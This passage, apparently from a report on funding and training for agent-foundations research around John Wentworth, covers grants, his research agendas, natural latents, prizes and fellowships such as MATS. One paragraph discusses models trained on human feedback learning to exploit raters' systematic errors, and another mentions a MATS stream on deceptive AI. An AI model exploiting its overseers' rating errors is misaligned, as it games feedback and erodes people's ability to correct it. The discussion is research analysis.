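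The managers responded by raising the score a grant needed. Bergal estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants they made earlier in 2022. Even with the higher standard, they were spending about $1 million a month in spring 2023, and on 3 July they had $992,870.53 left. They put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met the standard.

Bergal hoped to raise at least $10 million for the next year. By then the fund was trying to depend less on Open Philanthropy. As a transitional measure, Open Philanthropy agreed to give two dollars for every dollar from small donors for six months, up to $3.5 million. The full $3.5 million would have paid for about three and a half months at the spring rate.

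Both Mayers received six-month stipends in November 2022, which would have run out around May 2023. Leake's six-month stipend would have lasted until about August, and Wentworth's year of funding ended around September. Anyone who needed a renewal that summer was competing with a record number of applicants for very little money, and the managers had said in 2020 that they tended to expect more from renewals than from first grants.

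Slow decisions made this worse. The median wait for a response over the whole period was 29 days, about as long as Wentworth had waited in 2021. A researcher on a six-month grant would have to apply well before it ended, with perhaps four months of results to show.

Habryka considered paying people less. He noted that a great many good projects could no longer afford their earlier stipends, and thought it plausible that the fund should accept losing some talented people to survive a funding shortage. He was very unsure about this. Growing public concern about AI might bring in more donors, or it might bring in more researchers and push pay down.

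The effect of lower pay on a theorist would depend on what other jobs were available. Parikh wrote that some grantees could earn over $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies. Few companies were hiring people to develop a theory of abstraction, so someone like Wentworth would probably have had to change research topics to earn that much.

### The 2025 awards

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $34.92 million from its 2025 round, compared with $19.86 million in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

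Tallinn paid for the 2025 round with advice from twelve evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders. Each recommender wrote a function for every applicant, giving the value of an additional dollar at each level of funding. A recommender might consider a researcher's first $100,000 very useful and the second much less so. Tallinn wrote similar functions for how much money he wanted each recommender to direct. Software then simulated many ways of dividing the decisions among the recommenders, and Tallinn could adjust the final amounts.

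Several of the awards went to agent foundations. The fund recommended $593,000 for Sam Eisenstat's research programme, more than twice Wentworth's $258,000. It also recommended $230,000 for David Lorell, who works with Wentworth, and $202,000 for James Payor. The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory was recommended for $140,000, and two projects of the Agent Foundations Field Network for a total of $244,000. Including Wentworth's, these recommendations come to about $1.67 million, just under 5% of everything the fund recommended.

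That is close to the share the Long-Term Future Fund gave to such theory in 2022 and early 2023. The two funds had different donors and procedures, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But both figures suggest that foundational theory was a small, steady part of what these funders supported, and Wentworth received only a fraction of it.

The recommenders worked in three groups. The main group recommended $108,000 for Wentworth, and a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's views added $30,000. The largest part, $120,000, came from the "Freedom Track", three recommenders with their own budget for projects related to freedom. The fund had planned for them to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but they recommended $13.99 million, much of it for projects outside that subject. If they had kept to the plan, Wentworth would probably have received less.

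The main group recommended $634,000 for the researchers and projects listed above. One of its six members was Nate Soares, who had stopped sponsoring MIRI's agent foundations team a year earlier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did not publish each member's recommendations, so Soares may have supported these awards or been outvoted.

### Who pays in late 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave Wentworth his first grant, is closing. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its lead manager explained that other funders now make many small grants in AI safety and that the fund's managers had other valuable work to do. Another reason was the legal complexity of some grants, including those to individuals, who received most of the money in the tables above. Legally complex grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism,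 and the lead manager had begun to avoid some of them.

The managers planned to spend three-quarters of the roughly $3.7 million that remained on existing applications and similar projects, and to give the rest to a successor called the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds reported that the old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million.

The successor accepts applications from individuals at any time and typically makes grants below $150,000. Its scope includes technical safety research, so an independent theorist can apply. But its managers are mainly looking for founders. They expect a great deal of philanthropic money from AI wealth and think there are too few organisations to use it. A researcher who wants to work alone for years doesn't fit that plan very well.

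Much of the old fund's remaining money will go through a new platform, Lightcone Commons, which lets donors choose evaluators and share the cost of projects they all want to support. Evaluators can recommend people who have not applied, and they receive 2% of the money that donors let them direct. According to the launch post, the first round would be about $20 million, with more rounds to follow, ideally every three months. On that schedule, a researcher whose money is running out would have several chances a year to get more. The first grants had been decided by late 2026.

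Habryka, who recommended Wentworth's grant in 2019, also started the platform. Lightcone Infrastructure runs it along with LessWrong, and was the charity named to receive the 2025 money for Wentworth and Lorell. Lightcone waived its fees on the old fund's contribution to avoid a perceived conflict of interest. A commenter on the closing announcement welcomed this but pointed out that fees were a minor issue. In such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of their funders.

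Tallinn is still a major donor and joined the first Lightcone Commons round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned a main track of $10 million to $20 million for 2026, with results due in September. The fund's 2025 awards are the clearest case of a current funder paying directly for research on abstraction.

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supports agent foundations less directly, through a $160 million grant to Resolution, which employs the new agent foundations team. The team's members receive a salary without repeatedly applying for grants, but their jobs now depend on one organisation continuing to support the work. MIRI's researchers had a similar arrangement until 2024.

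The wider supply of money could shrink again. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted said an AI model had estimated 10%, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, another donor to the first Lightcone Commons round, had much of their wealth tied to AI. A crash could therefore reduce several sources of funding at once, as happened in 2022. Another commenter thought this might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI had stalled.

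## Research agendas published on the open web

With no employer to set his priorities, Wentworth had to choose his own, and from 2021 he published them on LessWrong with his reasons. A research agenda describes the problems a researcher will work on, why they matter and what would count as progress. Wentworth used his agendas to decide what to do next, to explain to funders why some abstract mathematics might matter for AI, and to offer problems to people he had never met. He wrote *Selection Theorems* largely for this last group.

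### An invitation to prove theorems

Wentworth began by asking what the "type signature" of an agent is. In programming, a type signature specifies the kinds of data a function takes and returns. For an agent, he wanted to know what its components are, what passes between them and the outside world, and how this abstract description relates to the molecules or circuits the agent is made of.

The coherence theorems give one set of answers. According to these theorems, an agent that avoids sure losses acts as if it had a utility function. The components are a utility function and a probability distribution. Both apply to the outcomes of bets defined in advance, and the agent's output is its choice of bet. The physical system only has to behave as if it had these components, so nobody can use the theorems to locate a utility function inside a brain.

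Wentworth thought neither the assumptions nor the answers were quite right for real agents. Theorists don't agree on what the input to a utility function should be. AI researchers often use the state of the world or its entire history, while people seem to care about things in their own picture of the world.

Wentworth thought a theorem could be useful even if it settled only one aspect of the type signature. It need not mention selection if it described what the best-performing systems look like. His example concerned systems whose preferences depend on their history, such as a financial market, which has no single utility function. Such a system behaves like a committee whose members each have a utility function, and it never chooses an outcome when another would be better for some member and worse for none. The result does not specify what the system knows about the world or how it works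 inside. Wentworth expected researchers to combine many such partial results and eventually unify most of them into a few fundamental theorems.

Wentworth told newcomers that they could start without reading the whole alignment literature. They could begin with an observation from biology, economics or machine learning. For example, organisms that stay in one place don't usually evolve brains, and he asked whether someone could turn this into a general theorem about agents. They could also repair an existing theorem that failed on a real system, which is how he had found the committee result. A third option was to strengthen a theorem. MIRI, for example, had shown that a market can carry out logical induction, and Wentworth had extended this by showing that every logical inductor behaves like a market. By 1 October 2021 he had posted a list of existing selection theorems and a list of ones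 he wanted.

### What readers did with it

One reader asked how such theorems would lead to a solution if alignment turned out to be hard, and a funder would want to know much the same thing before paying for the work. Wentworth replied that researchers cannot work out what people value without making extra assumptions about people, and that theorems about evolved agents could supply better assumptions. Researchers who worry that a trained network contains an agent with its own goals would also learn from them what to look for.

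Some of the people who took up the programme received grants. In April 2022 a project called "Selection Theorems for Modularity" appeared on LessWrong, and the next month the Long-Term Future Fund made its grant to Bushnaq, McDougall and Griffin for research on modularity. By September, a year after Wentworth introduced the term, the stated purpose of the grant to Hahnemann and Ademi included selection theorems.

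Dozens of posts link to *Selection Theorems*, but many are explanations or overviews of the field. A reader who looked back on it about two years later had seen little research on selection theorems since it was published and wondered if the problem was too hard for the field at that stage.

Another reviewer on LessWrong, who was keen to work on the programme, compared it with the theory of sorting. A program that sorts n items by comparing pairs has to distinguish n! possible orderings. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orderings. The program therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, a number that grows roughly as n log n. This bound holds on any computer and in any programming language, and the reviewer hoped for safety guarantees that would likewise survive changes in AI technology.

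The same reviewer thought "agent" was too narrow a word for what selection produces. A language model trained only to predict text can be powerful without fitting the usual picture of an agent, and theorems about agents might not apply to it. The reviewer suggested "artifact" for anything an optimisation process produces, including a brain, a trained network or a sorting algorithm. A "constructor theorem" would derive what sort of artifact an objective leads to, and an "artifact theorem" would infer from an artifact the objectives that could have produced it.

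The worry is reasonable, because the coherence theorems had already failed for markets by assuming too much. But the broader programme is also harder, because a brain and a sorting algorithm have so little in common that a theorem covering both may not be very informative about either.

### *The Plan* in 2021 and 2022

At the end of 2021 John Wentworth published *The Plan*, an overview of his priorities written as a conversation with a sceptic. The two main steps were to sort out researchers' confusions about agency and then to build an AI that learns human values and acts on them, an approach called ambitious value learning. Wentworth thought the plan had a better than even chance of working in time. His median guess was that human-level AI would arrive in 10 to 15 years, and he would change strategy only if that estimate fell to about two years.

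Abstraction came first on his list. He had already worked on it for a couple of years and now wanted a "thermometer" for it, a tool that could measure the abstractions in a simulation or a trained network. He hoped to demonstrate efficient algorithms in the first half of 2022, so that engineers could apply them to neural networks while he moved on.

Selection theorems came next, starting with modularity. Evolution and training tend to find solutions that work across a broad range of similar designs and keep working when the environment changes a little. This may make systems modular, but the arguments for it are informal. Wentworth wanted a proof, because a formula fitted to existing networks might fail once engineers built something different.

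Wentworth also had to explain why he expected to move faster than MIRI. He thought its researchers had mostly asked how to design a safe AI, when they should have been trying to understand agents in general. His main example was their work on agents that build copies of themselves. MIRI studied these agents using formal systems that prove things about their successors, while Wentworth thought the problem could be a starting point for a model of evolution, which researchers could check against real organisms. He added that MIRI was still the best organisation for this kind of work, and that his criticism applied to some of its researchers much more than others.

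Wentworth advised grant applicants to explain what the important problems are and how they will solve them, and *The Plan* did both. In September 2022, he received a stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund for applications of natural abstraction, which matched the next step in *The Plan*. The fund published too little about the grant to show whether the document persuaded the fund's managers.

By December 2022 Wentworth had missed his target for the algorithms. His attempt to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, basically didn't work. A more limited experiment on a small image-generating network went quite well. He thought theory was moving faster than expected and practice slightly slower, and noted that this can be a sign of a theory losing touch with reality. He had spent much of his time on conferences and training people. He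 was a little more optimistic than before, and privately estimated that the work would take another seven years.

He had also changed the second step. Human values remained the long-term aim, but an early powerful AI might be easier to point at another target, such as corrigibility, which means letting people correct it. Researchers would have to find out which targets a network's own concepts could express. His daily work stayed the same, because he thought he needed a theory of abstraction whichever target was best.

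### The bottleneck argument

Wentworth made the fullest case for that belief in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). His plan now relied on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. Once researchers understood abstraction well enough to make interpretability reliable, they would look through a model's concepts for a good target. They would then write that target into the part of the system that searches for plans, a step Wentworth called "retargeting the search".

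He did not expect events to follow this route exactly, so he argued that a problem blocking many of the routes researchers have thought of probably also blocks some they haven't, including the one the world ends up taking. In 1940, for example, nobody trying to build an amplifier out of solid materials knew which design would work, but quick prototypes and good measuring tools would have helped with almost any of them.

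The next premise is that different approaches to alignment all get stuck on abstraction. Interpretability researchers often decide in advance what to treat as the basic unit of a network, such as a single neuron, and then find that the unit responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks they have chosen the wrong units, and that the natural ones depend on the network and the world it learned from. A theory of abstraction should explain how to find them.

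Researchers on embedded agency who try to define a thing that copies itself have to say what makes one thing a copy of another, since even a bacterium's offspring are not identical to it atom by atom. A related difficulty comes up with human values. Someone who plants a tree wants the tree itself to be healthy, and would not be content with a false belief that it is. Yet "the tree" is a concept in that person's mind, and an AI would need a way to get from the concept to the object. Other people think alignment depends mainly on better methods in philosophy. Wentworth guessed that 60% to 80% of philosophy consists of working out precisely what people mean by their concepts.

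Some plans don't seem to need any theory of abstraction, so Wentworth also has to argue that they will fail. One such plan is to train a model on human feedback and fix problems as they appear. He gave this roughly a 10% chance of working, because people make systematic errors when they rate a model's behaviour, and the model can learn to exploit those errors. Developers also can't fix problems they never notice. If they ask an AI to do the alignment research for them, they still need to understand the subject well enough to ask the right questions and recognise a bad answer. The bottleneck argument depends heavily on these rebuttals, because if ordinary testing and correction has a good chance of success, developers can go ahead without Wentworth's theory.

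Finally, there has to be a general theory to find. Many people expect real concepts to be so endlessly complicated that any precise definition eventually breaks down. Wentworth's main counterexample is mutual information, a concept from information theory. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a device leaking secrets through its radio signal. If the engineer only ensures that the signal has zero correlation with the secrets, an eavesdropper may still recover them from more complicated statistical patterns. Making the mutual information zero means that the signal and the secrets are statistically independent, so no analysis of the signal will help. This definition holds up however hard someone tries to get around it, and Wentworth hopes to find similar ones for the concepts that matter in alignment.

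### Too few examples?

Commenters on *The Plan − 2025 Update* doubted that a single theory could cover so much. One compared Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell with the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for leaping from a few cases to general principles. The commenter thought their theory lumped together very different things, such as a particular rigid object and a category like "tree", a distinction linguists learn in an introductory course. The commenter thought it would be better to study many individual words in detail and generalise slowly.

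A second commenter thought that asking for the formula for good concepts was like asking for the formula for a strong economy, since both depend on a great many separate ideas. They guessed that 10,000 people in history had contributed at least as much as Wentworth to the understanding of concepts. The first commenter strongly disagreed and ranked Wentworth's work on the philosophy of alignment third, behind that of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Douglas Hofstadter, but had stopped following the research in detail in mid-2024.

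Another objection concerned the evidence. Wentworth and Lorell had asked why nearly every technical diagram, from electronic circuits to lists of software dependencies, consists of parts joined by lines. They wondered if all high-level descriptions of the world naturally take this form. A commenter replied that people only draw diagrams of things they can follow. Nobody draws one to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because it would need a vast number of arrows. If so, the diagrams in textbooks are a biased sample that reflects the limits of human attention as much as the world itself.

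These criticisms weaken the bottleneck argument even if all of Wentworth's proofs are correct. Gases and radio signals show that some summaries are robust, but the argument depends on the same theory also explaining what a neuron represents, what counts as a copy of a bacterium and what people mean by fairness. If those are separate problems, solving one of them will help with one plan but not the others.

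The commenters also argued about retargeting the search. The second commenter thought that a mind's values are spread throughout it, so changing them might be as hard as building a new mind. The commenter imagined editing a person alone on an island so that they would spend 50 years on one mathematical problem, and predicted that the person would eventually wonder why they were doing it. A respondent pointed out that people can easily make plans for goals they don't have, so at least some of their planning ability can be redirected for a short time. After several hours of thought, the second commenter became slightly more hopeful but still considered long-term changes very difficult.

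### Looking for the next foothold

The main progress Wentworth reported in 2023 was the theory of natural latents. A natural latent is a variable that makes parts of a system independent once it is known, and can be recovered from any of the parts. If someone rolls a biased die 1,000 times, the bias is approximately a natural latent for the first 500 rolls and the last 500. Either half gives a good estimate of the bias, and anyone who already knows the bias learns nothing about one half from the other. Wentworth's earlier mathematics required infinite systems and worked poorly with approximations. The new theory removed both problems.

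He also gave up leading the work on selection theorems. He now thought singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible settings, had the right overall picture and that its researchers were going in the right direction. He hoped their results and his would eventually combine into a "grand theorem" showing that structures inside trained or evolved systems come to match natural abstractions in their surroundings.

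This left less for others to do. In 2021 he had described a programme that many people could work on in parallel. By 2023 he could think of only two parts that others could usefully take on, corrigibility and singular learning theory. Almost everything else depended on abstraction. The document still helped some readers understand the field, and one reviewer said it had shown them what people actually work on.

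The following year, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to turn natural latents into an image editor that would let users change an object in a picture by changing the corresponding variable inside an image-generating network. It did not work very well, and they learned so little from it that they came to see the project as a major mistake. They also spent several weeks on fluid mechanics without notable results, but they did extend the theory in several directions.

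Wentworth was more disappointed with the field. In 2021 he had predicted that within about five years alignment researchers would have a common set of questions and tools, and in 2022 he thought this was happening. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope of this and put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He kept the same route to alignment, but he and Lorell now assumed they would have to do more of the work themselves.

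In the 2025 update, the most recent version of *The Plan*, they kept their route but changed what they were working on. They described natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold anyone had found on the core problem, but did not think the theory could take them much further by itself. They now aimed mainly to find the next foothold, and said they did not know what it would look like. The general support recommended for them that year suited this search better than a grant tied to a named result would have.

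They were approaching the problem from two directions. One, the "territory-first" approach, starts with physical systems, such as the gas in a box, and looks for the properties that make a particular summary suitable for them. Natural latents can show which quantities belong in a high-level description, but not which laws connect those quantities, how best to represent the information, or how to generate a realistic arrangement of molecules from the summary.

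In the "mind-first" approach, researchers would train networks of different designs on images or video and look for things they all represent in similar ways. Ideally they would discover general rules for how networks record patterns in the world. They could then use these rules to read natural abstractions out of a network without knowing in advance what they were. Progress on either approach should help with the other.

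Wentworth and Lorell had done much less on the mind-first side, and expected to need singular learning theory or something like it. A commenter warned that the basic version of that theory describes a learner that can compare every possible setting of a network, while real training moves in small steps from its current setting. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place. Training would have to find it by chance, which would take on the order of e^(1000c) steps, for some constant c. If the network could learn the same solution in useful pieces of at most 50 parts, it would take only on the order of e^(50c) steps. What a network learns would then depend on the path training takes as well as on how good the final solution is. The commenter had not worked this out rigorously.

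### Two prizes of $500

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell also offered strangers $500 for a proof about two versions of the natural latent. In the stochastic version, each part of the system provides about the same information about the latent but may leave its exact value uncertain, as with the bias of the die. In the deterministic version, either part alone determines the value almost completely. Deterministic latents are much easier to work with, and the pair wanted to know if they could safely ignore the other kind. They asked for a proof that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is nearly as good. They would accept errors two or three times as large, and might pay part of the money for a strong counterexample.

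In May they offered another $500 for solving a related problem about information that two parts of a system both contain. They asked whether there is always a single variable that captures what every such piece of shared information reveals about the system. A good enough answer would also solve the April problem and earn the full $1,000. They said they might divide the money among people who posted important intermediate steps, so that nobody had a reason to keep unfinished ideas private.

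Several commenters tried the problems. One worked through an example with biased coins, and Wentworth corrected the details and encouraged the approach. Another recognised the May problem as an extension of a known question in information theory and doubted that it would be easy, and later sketched a possible counterexample without a complete proof.

Wentworth and Lorell spent most of the next four months on the April problem themselves. That August they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), closed the prize and jokingly awarded it to themselves. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen were about to start on the problem when the proof was announced, as they explained in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). They studied the proof instead, and after about 20 hours they found a step that didn't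 work. Nobody managed to repair it, and Lorell didn't publish a new, computer-checked proof until August 2026.

Neither prize is known to have paid anyone outside the pair. Each was worth a quarter of Habryka's 2019 estimate of the cost of processing a grant. A prize needs no application or references, and an unknown solver can win it as easily as a famous one. But a prize doesn't fund entrants while they work, and they may win nothing. The prize drew Harwood and Gillen's attention to the problem, but they needed other money to work on it. They spent 20 hours finding the flaw, several days confirming it and months of part-time work looking for another proof. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, paid for Harwood's share, and both men had earlier received grants from the Long-Term Future Fund.

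## Apprenticeships, fellowships and research camps

Newcomers who wanted to work on Wentworth's problems had very few teachers. From 2021, funders paid for several kinds of training, including an apprenticeship for one person, fellowships with dozens of places and a small research group that paid its members by the hour.

### One apprentice

In 2021 someone asked Wentworth what he would do with more funding, and his main answer was to take on an apprentice. He wrote in *The Apprentice Experiment* that he had planned to screen applicants for basic technical skills and a compatible personality, then pick one at random. He wanted to test whether he could train a good researcher, and choosing someone already exceptional would have spoiled the test. Instead he took on Aysajan Eziz, who had posted on LessWrong asking if anyone wanted an apprentice. Wentworth thought Eziz's résumé was typical enough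 for the experiment to work, although few people would write such a post.

They began with exercises, including several days of writing practice. They looked for problems worth working on by asking themselves what science-fiction technologies or magic powers they would like to have. Wentworth wanted Eziz to settle on 10 to 20 hard problems and build projects around them.

Bergal and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund granted Eziz $45,000 for nine months. Habryka had little information about Eziz but recommended the grant because he thought Wentworth was doing some of the most promising research in alignment and wanted more people to work with him. Applicants usually needed a reference or a record of their own, but Wentworth's record was enough for this grant.

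Eziz does not appear among the recipients of the fund's theory grants over the next year and a half. Another LessWrong writer who copied the experiment called it a disaster for themselves and most of their apprentices, and later did better with two assistants under a looser arrangement. Two attempts are weak evidence about apprenticeship in general, but it is certainly a slow way to build a field. In 2022 Wentworth began teaching groups.

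### Wentworth's stream at MATS

The groups were part of MATS, which the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) had started in late 2021. The Long-Term Future Fund had given SERI $60,000 in general support in spring 2021. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z, 2022) listed Wentworth among the mentors for a summer programme in Berkeley. The programme had 31 scholars and seven mentors and began with five weeks online, according to *Johannes Treutlein*, MATS's profile of one of the scholars.

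Wentworth put his scholars in teams of three, as he described that year in *MATS Models*. A theorist developed the mathematics and an experimentalist wrote the code. The third member, whom he called a "distillitator", helped the theorist put vague ideas into words and wrote up the team's work. Wentworth had found that few people are good at even two of these jobs. He also thought that in larger groups, someone usually ends up watching the others.

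He wanted theory and experiment in the same team because there are far too many possible theories to test one at a time. Experiments help narrow them down, but a researcher needs a theory to know which experiments to run. Scholars could do each other's jobs, but each was responsible for making sure their own got done.

In one exercise, a scholar tried to turn an intuition into a mathematical conjecture while a partner asked for concrete examples. The partner was not allowed to suggest ideas, because the scholar could easily replace a vague intuition with someone else's by accident. Wentworth's example was a party whose host wants ten people in one room. They could spend the evening in many other ways, and the plan fails if the host sends half of them a different time or place. The general claim is that a system can only steer the world towards a narrow set of outcomes if its actions consistently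 point the same way. The pair then looked for a formula that expressed this, imagined changing details of the party, and checked that the formula allowed the same changes.

Wentworth taught again that winter. SERI's call for applications (2022) also listed Nate Soares, Vanessa Kosoy and Richard Ngo as mentors. One of Wentworth's scholars described his course in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. The group met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour. Different weeks covered experiments, writing, theory and research strategy. In one session, the scholars had to work out where a metal ball would land after rolling off a toy racetrack, ideally well enough to catch it in a cup on the first try.

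Parts of the course were too hard for the time available. In the second week the scholars trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then analysed how its errors would change if they adjusted its internal settings. The participant and several others made little progress. In the theory week they tried to define the boundary of an agent mathematically, which the participant found useful and fun. A later session on conjectures went badly, and Wentworth said he had run it wrongly. A conjecture states that some properties follow from others, but many of the scholars had defined a concept precisely without claiming that anything followed from it.

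Wentworth had skipped this basic lesson in mathematical research because earlier groups had needed different help. People said they got a lot out of doing each workshop once, but he admitted he had no idea how often they should repeat them or whether the skills lasted.

### What the scholars did next

Thomas Larsen is the best-documented member of the stream. He worked with Wentworth in summer 2022 and with Soares the following winter. During this time he wrote a detailed overview of approaches to AI safety. According to MATS, he continued his work at MIRI and then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. He is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project and has been a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund.

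Larsen said that without MATS he would have been studying infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning that Kosoy helped develop, because he liked mathematics and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. He formed such a view through MATS, so the programme seems to have helped him choose his own direction, and he eventually chose to leave theory.

No complete public list of the stream's members and publications is known, so the number who still work on abstraction can't be counted reliably. Published records include the winter participant's account and some shared documents in which scholars listed alignment proposals and ways each could fail. Wentworth also turned his feedback on the summer scholars' plans into a post with advice on choosing projects.

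MATS also affected theory through scholars Wentworth didn't mentor. Jesse Hoogland joined a stream on deceptive AI under Evan Hubinger, became interested in how systems develop during training, and now directs Timaeus, which studies singular learning theory. Wentworth was relying on that theory by 2023.

### MATS after it grew

MATS soon had much more money than any independent theorist. Open Philanthropy recommended $457,380 for its London programme in *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022) and another $245,000 in *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023). Both grants went to Conjecture, an AI company that worked with SERI. They total $702,380, more than the $553,000 recorded for Wentworth's research between 2019 and 2025.

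Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported that the winter 2023–24 programme accepted 63 of 429 applicants. Kosoy returned as a mentor, but Wentworth was not listed as one. The organisers chose the mentors, who then chose their scholars. They assessed each mentor by asking how much the research might reduce catastrophic risk, what experts they trusted thought of it, and whether it might lead to a new way of understanding the problem. Unusual theoretical work has a chance under the last question, but the organisers' choice of mentors still determined which subjects a newcomer could study.

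The organisers knew this could affect the whole field, which they estimated at about 500 technical researchers. That winter, 52% of the scholars' presentations included interpretability research, and the organisers planned to reduce its share in the next programmes.

AI Safety Support, a separate organisation, paid MATS scholars $30 an hour. By the end of the programme, scholars considered most obstacles to an alignment career smaller than before, but they considered funding a bigger one. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the field's funders, had recently run short of money.

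In 2026 MATS fellows spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. They receive $1,250 a week plus housing and can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months. More than 527 researchers have taken part since 2021, and MATS reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Foundational theory is one of seven tracks, which also include governance and biosecurity. The MATS website does not list the number of places in each track, so theory's share is unknown. Every fellow can also spend $2,000 a week on computing, though a theorist may need little of it.

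Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, leads one of the theory streams. He says in MATS's *Richard Ngo* that existing theories of agency describe groups of agents poorly, especially when the agents model, threaten or merge with one another. He has invited fellows to help build a theory of "coalitional agency". This is close to Wentworth's interest in systems that behave like committees, although Ngo starts more from philosophy and game theory than from physics.

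Ngo gives his fellows a lot of freedom, as long as they try to understand something interesting clearly. One project treated a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game whose interests partly conflict. Another tried to extend known results about programs that cooperate because each can prove that the other will to cases where they can only assign probabilities. Ngo requires no qualifications and selects mainly for clear thinking. He meets each fellow for one or two hours a week.

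### Researchers from other sciences

The founders of PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, wanted to recruit people with expertise in another science. In late 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $305,000 for PIBBSS's first summer fellowship, 15% of the money it granted in that round. Fellows from fields outside AI would spend 10 to 12 weeks on projects chosen by alignment mentors, for example on connections between evolution and AI safety.

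Hubinger supported the grant mainly because strong mentors wanted to take part. He worried most that fellows with little background in AI safety might leave the field afterwards. He thought the field needed such people badly enough to take the risk, and that the fund would at least learn how many stayed. A later donor gave PIBBSS $25,000, explaining in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that it mainly supported basic research, some of which was unlikely to succeed but might be critical if alignment turned out to be very hard. The same donor estimated that about half of MATS's technical research was also basic, but this half included interpretability and tests of AI models as well as agent foundations.

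In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* (2023), Nora Ammann, a co-founder of PIBBSS, discussed how to recruit experienced scientists with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott. When they considered what they would do with $500,000 and two capable full-time staff, MacDermott proposed "Reverse MATS". He said many young people had read a great deal about alignment but had no mentor, while many senior academics had relevant expertise but knew nothing about alignment. Reverse MATS would send the young people to work as the academics' research assistants, in fields such as information theory or complex systems. Together they would look for a connection with alignment and perhaps develop a new research agenda.

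The junior partner would save the senior one from mistakes that are obvious to people in the field. For example, an academic new to the field could spend months on a proposal that assumes an AI system will adopt whatever goal its developers reward in training. Someone who had read widely on LessWrong would spot the problem at once.

The academics would be harder to find because they would not apply to a fellowship for beginners. Organisers would have to approach them individually or meet them at workshops and conferences. The participants could not think of a good introduction to help an academic justify studying agency as a way to reduce AI risk. They also thought money would not persuade academics, who choose problems that interest them and suit methods they have spent years learning. Another suggestion was to rely less on the young assistants and more on introducing experts to the right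 problems and to each other.

Gietelink Oldenziel thought that small groups make much of the progress in science by building up very specific knowledge over many years. Outsiders find it hard to tell which of these groups are doing valuable work, and a group may solve several parts of a problem before it has a result anyone can use. He also thought that many talented young people in alignment were wasting their energy reinventing things that specialists already knew. If he is right, a ten-week fellowship can introduce someone to the subject, but the research itself needs a much longer commitment. Reverse MATS would get around this by starting with people who already have the expertise.

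The participants wanted academics to keep AI risk firmly in mind, because some ways of studying agency have no bearing on alignment. One commenter disagreed, arguing that Shannon, Darwin and Faraday had all explored open-ended questions before they had their theories, and that a researcher who starts from a specific alignment problem may miss something surprising about agents. Another drew a comparison with climate scientists, who may choose their field to reduce the harm from climate change but on an ordinary day are trying to understand the climate. Mentors have to choose early between open-ended exploration and a specific alignment problem, because a fellow with only ten weeks cannot explore very far before settling on a project.

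### The AI Safety Camp

The AI Safety Camp required less commitment than a fellowship. Participants worked in teams on a project to see whether alignment research suited them. David Reber planned to build his cautious AI agent there.

The Long-Term Future Fund, already the camp's most reliable funder, gave it $85,000 in spring 2021. Habryka had been uneasy about an earlier grant because he thought the participants got too little feedback and guidance from experienced researchers. Everyone at the second camp had produced something, such as a paper or software, but he could not find any alignment researcher who had commented on the results.

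Before recommending the 2021 grant, Habryka surveyed some past participants and talked to alumni who had since done promising work. Some said they had benefited a great deal, and nobody he contacted thought attending had been much worse for them than their best alternative. These responses probably make the camp look better than it was, because Habryka deliberately spoke to some of its successes. The Long-Term Future Fund reported that he still thought the mentoring was weak and had barely improved. He recommended the grant anyway because newcomers wanted events like this, there were few others, and refusing would not have led to a better camp.

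In early 2024 Alex Altair led a team of six at the camp, so this group did have someone to guide it in agent foundations. They worked a few hours a week on whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. Learning the background took about six weeks, and the project ended before they could find and prove a theorem.

One of the six was Alfred Harwood, who had completed a PhD on feedback loops in quantum mechanics. The camp got him interested in agent foundations, and he later helped run Altair's research group. Another member, the theoretical physicist Einar Urdshals, later used singular learning theory to study AI models as a fellow at ERA, according to ERA's *Our Fellows*.

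### Dovetail's first fellows

Altair had already been a fellow at MIRI and a scholar at MATS, and had dropped out of college twice. In September 2024 he posted an advertisement, *Work with me on agent foundations independent fellowship*, offering $25 an hour for 20 hours a week over three months, paid from a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Applicants had two interviews, were paid $200 to spend a few hours writing a proposal, and then discussed it with him in a third interview. The group became known as Dovetail.

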